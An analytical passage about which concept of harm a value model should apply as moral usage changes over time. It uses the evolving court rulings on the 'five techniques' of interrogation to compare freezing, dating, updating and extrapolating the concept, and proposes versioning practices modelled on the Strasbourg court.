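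Suppose a value model is given a description of the five techniques, without names or dates, and must classify them as torture or not. Its developers could have it apply any of four concepts of torture. The table shows the verdicts that follow if the developers rely on court rulings.

| Target | Verdict on the five techniques | Data the developers need |
|---|---|---|
| the concept at the time of training | not torture for a model built in 1978, even if people still use it in 2021; probably torture for one built in 2021 | one set of current labels |
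| the concept of a stated date | not torture for 1978; probably torture for 2021 | labels, rulings or texts from that date, by a stated group of people |
| a concept updated as usage changes | not torture at first, then probably torture at some point after 1999 | new labels for the same cases at regular intervals |
| the concept people would reach after reflection or progress | unknown, since nobody has finished reflecting | judgments of the same people before and after they learn more facts and hear arguments |

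### Freezing the concept at the time of training

Most developers use the training period's concept by default, because they collect labels once and train on them. The best argument for doing so deliberately is that other people can check the result. When the standard is a fixed set of labels, developers can count each disagreement between the model and the labels as an error. Nobody can shift the standard by using a word more loosely or by campaigning for a new definition.

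The main failure is that the model keeps the mistakes of its period. A ministry that still used the 1978 model in 2003 would have got the answer that hooding and wall-standing were not torture. The harm would have depended on which other categories the model reported. The 1978 Court condemned the techniques as inhuman, so a model that had learned all the Court's categories would have classified them as unlawful. A model that answered only "torture" or "not torture" would have left this out, and the ministry might have taken "not torture" as permission.

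Philosophers who write about the long-term future call the larger version of this danger value lock-in, where the values of one period become fixed for a very long time because something prevents people from revising them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu, who also led the work on ProgressGym, and three co-authors, looked for an early form of it. The paper describes a loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and later learns from what the users write. The researchers simulated the loop with artificial agents and analysed records of real conversations with ChatGPT. The diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions, and the drops lasted.

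The finding fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. A new version may attract different users or lead existing users to bring it different tasks, and either could reduce the variety of topics without changing anyone's beliefs. The researchers also did not follow people over years to see whether their values became harder to change.

A new model can inherit the old concept if it learns from text that earlier models helped to write, or if its developers reuse old labels and guidelines. Companies replace their models within months, but this prevents lock-in only if the developers also collect new judgments from people.

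### Fixing the concept to a stated date

A developer can instead deliberately choose a date and tell users what it is. This is plainly the right choice for some tasks. A historian may want to know how a court of 1978 would have classified an act. Two researchers who measure abuse in the same texts five years apart need the same standard, which users of Perspective API did not have when its scores changed. Stating the date is also fair to the people a model judges, because they can look up the standard it applies and plan accordingly.

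But choosing a date does not settle which concept to use, because people at the same time can disagree. The first five verdicts in the earlier table all fall between 1971 and 1978, and they range from morally acceptable to torture. The Commission found unanimously that the techniques were torture, and two years later the Court ruled 13 to 4, on the same evidence, that they were not. Developers who wanted "the 1978 concept of torture" would have to say whether they meant that of the thirteen judges, the four dissenters, the Commission or the public. No poll seems to record what the public would have said about these particular techniques.

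A concept is not correct just because it was in use on a particular date, and the choice of date may determine the verdict. The American lawyers who wanted interrogators to have more freedom in 2002, for example, had a reason to prefer a judgment from 1978 to one from 1999.

Old records may also lack the facts that a later concept requires, as the 2018 judgment illustrates. Long-term effects now help to distinguish torture from lesser ill-treatment, but the Commission could not establish them in 1976. A developer who relabelled its files by the current standard would sometimes have the same problem. The same would happen with bullying if old school records did not state whether the aggressor had more power than the victim, or with trauma if old medical records did not state how a patient had learned of a death.

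### Following usage as it changes

A model whose developers kept collecting labels would have come to classify the treatment as the judges of 2021 did. The best argument for updating a model is that people correct moral mistakes, and an updated model adopts those corrections without anyone having to predict them. It also keeps using words as its users do, so they understand its answers.

But a model updated to match current usage follows every change, whatever caused it. Usage may widen because people have learned something about suffering, or only because severe cases have become rarer, as in the experiments with dots and faces. It may also narrow for bad reasons. In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The government withdrew that advice in 2004. A model updated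 in 2003 on American official documents could have learned the narrow definition, and its developers would have seen only that it matched current usage.

Models can also cause some of the drift. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in 2025. In one experiment, participants saw sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set looked more happy or more sad on average. They chose sad 53% of the time, and an image-recognition model trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time. New participants who saw the model's answers became more inclined to choose sad, and the shift was larger than when people exchanged answers with one another.

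A model can therefore amplify a small bias in its labels and pass the stronger bias back to people. Judging faces for an hour is far from judging torture over decades, but some evidence suggests that language models affect how people use words outside the laboratory. Hiromu Yakura, who later ran the experiment with talkie, and others found that speakers in academic talks and podcasts used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. This shows that people pick up a model's vocabulary, but not that they have changed what they count as harm.

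A simple calculation shows how such a loop could move a harm concept. Suppose people rate the severity of ill-treatment from 0 to 10 and call it torture from a threshold *t* of 6 upwards. A model trained on their labels makes a small error *e*, so that its threshold is 0.5 too low. People who use the model move a fraction *k* of the way towards it, say one-fifth. Their new threshold is

*t*′ = *t* − *k* × *e* = 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.9

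If the developers train the next model on these people and it makes the same error, the threshold falls to 5.8, and after ten rounds it is 5. In this invented example, the concept has widened by a whole point although nobody has learned anything new. If the model's error were in the other direction, the concept would narrow just as steadily.

Developers could stop a model from drifting by freezing it, but it would still influence its users' concept. If people had good reasons to lower their threshold from 6 to 4 while the model stayed at 6, the same rule would move their threshold back up to 4.4 after one round.

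One way to estimate the model's influence is to collect some labels from people who have not seen its verdicts. If these people and the model's regular users classify the same cases differently, and use of the model was randomly assigned, the difference is probably due to the model. This becomes harder as more people use such systems, because eventually most labellers will have used them or read text they generated.

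### Aiming at what people would conclude on reflection

The judges of 1978 presumably wanted to decide correctly whether the techniques were torture, rather than to apply "the concept of 1978", and would have wanted to know if they had made a mistake. On this view, a model should aim at the concept people would hold if they had thought longer and known more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed something similar in 2004 for the goals of a powerful AI system and called it coherent extrapolated volition. The best argument for this target is that it is the only one of the four under which the opinion of a whole period can be wrong.

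The main problem is that nobody has labels from people who have finished reflecting. Developers would have to decide what counts as reflection, and their own views could affect that choice. Some would give participants medical evidence on sleep deprivation, others accounts by victims of terrorism, and the participants might reach different conclusions. Such experiments would still produce useful data. If most people who first said that the techniques were not torture changed their answer after learning what the techniques did to the men, and few moved the other way, that would be a reason to prefer the wider concept regardless of its date.

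An easier method is to extrapolate, as ProgressGym did when it projected past preferences forward. Suppose the threshold for torture was 8 out of 10 in 1978 and 6 in 1999 (the figures are again invented). A straight line gives 4 in 2020, 2 in 2041 and 0 in 2062, when every unkind act would count as torture. At some point before then, the forecast would class a missed meal as torture, although the Commission doubted in 1976 that a restricted diet alone even breached Article 3. People who lower a threshold for good reasons also have reasons to stop, and a straight-line forecast ignores both.

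Extrapolation also assumes that moral change has a direction, and the evidence on this is divided. In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment* (2023), Stefan Leach, Andrew Kitchin and Robbie Sutton used embeddings of nineteenth- and twentieth-century texts to measure how closely words of moral concern were associated with words for people, animals and the environment. All three associations grew stronger over time, as one would expect if people had extended their concern to more and more beings.

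For *Twentieth century morality* (2019), Melissa Wheeler, Melanie McGrath and Nick Haslam counted how often 304 moral words appeared in English-language books between 1900 and 2007. General moral words such as "good", "bad" and "evil", and words about purity, became much rarer until about 1980 and then recovered sharply. Words about harm and care rose steeply only after 1980. Words about authority peaked around the late 1960s, while words about group loyalty rose throughout the century.

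The two studies measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Writers can associate animals more closely with compassion while using moral words less often overall. But the studies support very different forecasts. In 1979, someone extrapolating from general moral words would have predicted that moral language would keep declining, just before it revived. The associations in the 2023 study might have given a better forecast, but only to someone who knew in advance which measure to trust.

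Neither study shows that people became morally better. Writers may express more concern for animals in the same decades that farmers cage more of them. The rise in harm words after 1980 roughly coincides with much of the concept creep that Haslam described, so it cannot show whether that creep was an improvement. Calling a trend progress requires a moral argument for its direction, and a developer who trains a model to continue the trend assumes that argument without stating it.

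### What the courts do, and what it would ask of developers

The courts have not settled on any one of the four targets. The Strasbourg court applies its current concept in open cases but leaves final judgments as they are, even those it would now decide differently. It publishes its reasons, votes and dissenting opinions. Its 1999 judgment allowed for later changes of classification but did not predict them.

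In this scheme, the date of the acts matters less than whether the Court has already ruled on them. The officers beat Selmouni in 1991, before the Court announced its firmer approach, but the judges still applied that approach to his case. The Hooded Men's case was different because the Court had already decided it. A developer who copied this rule would let a model judge an old post by the current policy if nobody had ruled on the post before, but would not reopen earlier decisions whenever the policy changed.

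Developers would first have to date every verdict, as Pozzobon and her co-authors recommend for toxicity scores, and keep old versions of the model usable. They would also have to revise the concept on announced dates instead of letting it shift with each round of training. At each revision, they could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of case descriptions, including borderline ones like the five techniques, and publish every verdict that changed.

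Developers would need to give a reason for each change and say whether they had learned a new fact, lowered a threshold or dropped a criterion. "Our raters now answer differently" would not be enough, because ratings can change through either correction or drift. Developers could improve on the Court's 1999 ruling by arguing that the new standard is right as well as reporting that standards have risen.

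Old decisions would stand unless they rested on a mistake of fact. The Court revises judgments in such cases, for example when it learns that an applicant had died before it ruled. A platform would likewise reopen a case in which its model had mistaken a quotation for a threat, but not one in which the model had correctly applied a rule that has since changed. This approach protects people from punishment under a standard that did not exist when the platform cleared them. It is harder to defend when the old decision went against someone, because a user banned for a remark the platform now permits has little reason to value legal certainty. Developers could let such users apply again and have the model judge them as new cases.

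The later history of the 1978 ruling also suggests marking superseded models and datasets clearly. Companies and researchers copy them, much as lawyers quote old judgments, and someone who wants a lenient filter can keep using an outdated one. A notice with the old version could list the kinds of case that its successor labels differently. Developers would need to keep full descriptions of the cases, not only the labels, because a later concept may depend on facts that seemed irrelevant earlier.

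A model trained only on the majority label would learn "not torture" from the 1978 judgment as confidently as if the judges had been unanimous. If it learned the 13 to 4 split, it could report that the case was contested, which is useful to know when a concept may be about to change.

Some of what makes the courts' method acceptable would be hard to transfer. The Strasbourg judges spent several sessions over ten months on one case and signed their names to the result, whereas a value model may classify millions of cases without giving reasons for any. Developers could realistically give reasons only for changes to the concept and review only a sample of verdicts. The United Kingdom had also formally accepted the Court's jurisdiction before the case began. People whose cases a company's model classifies have at most agreed to its terms of service, and many, such as someone insulted in another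 person's post, have agreed to nothing. Publishing reasons would show them why the concept changed but give them no say in the change.
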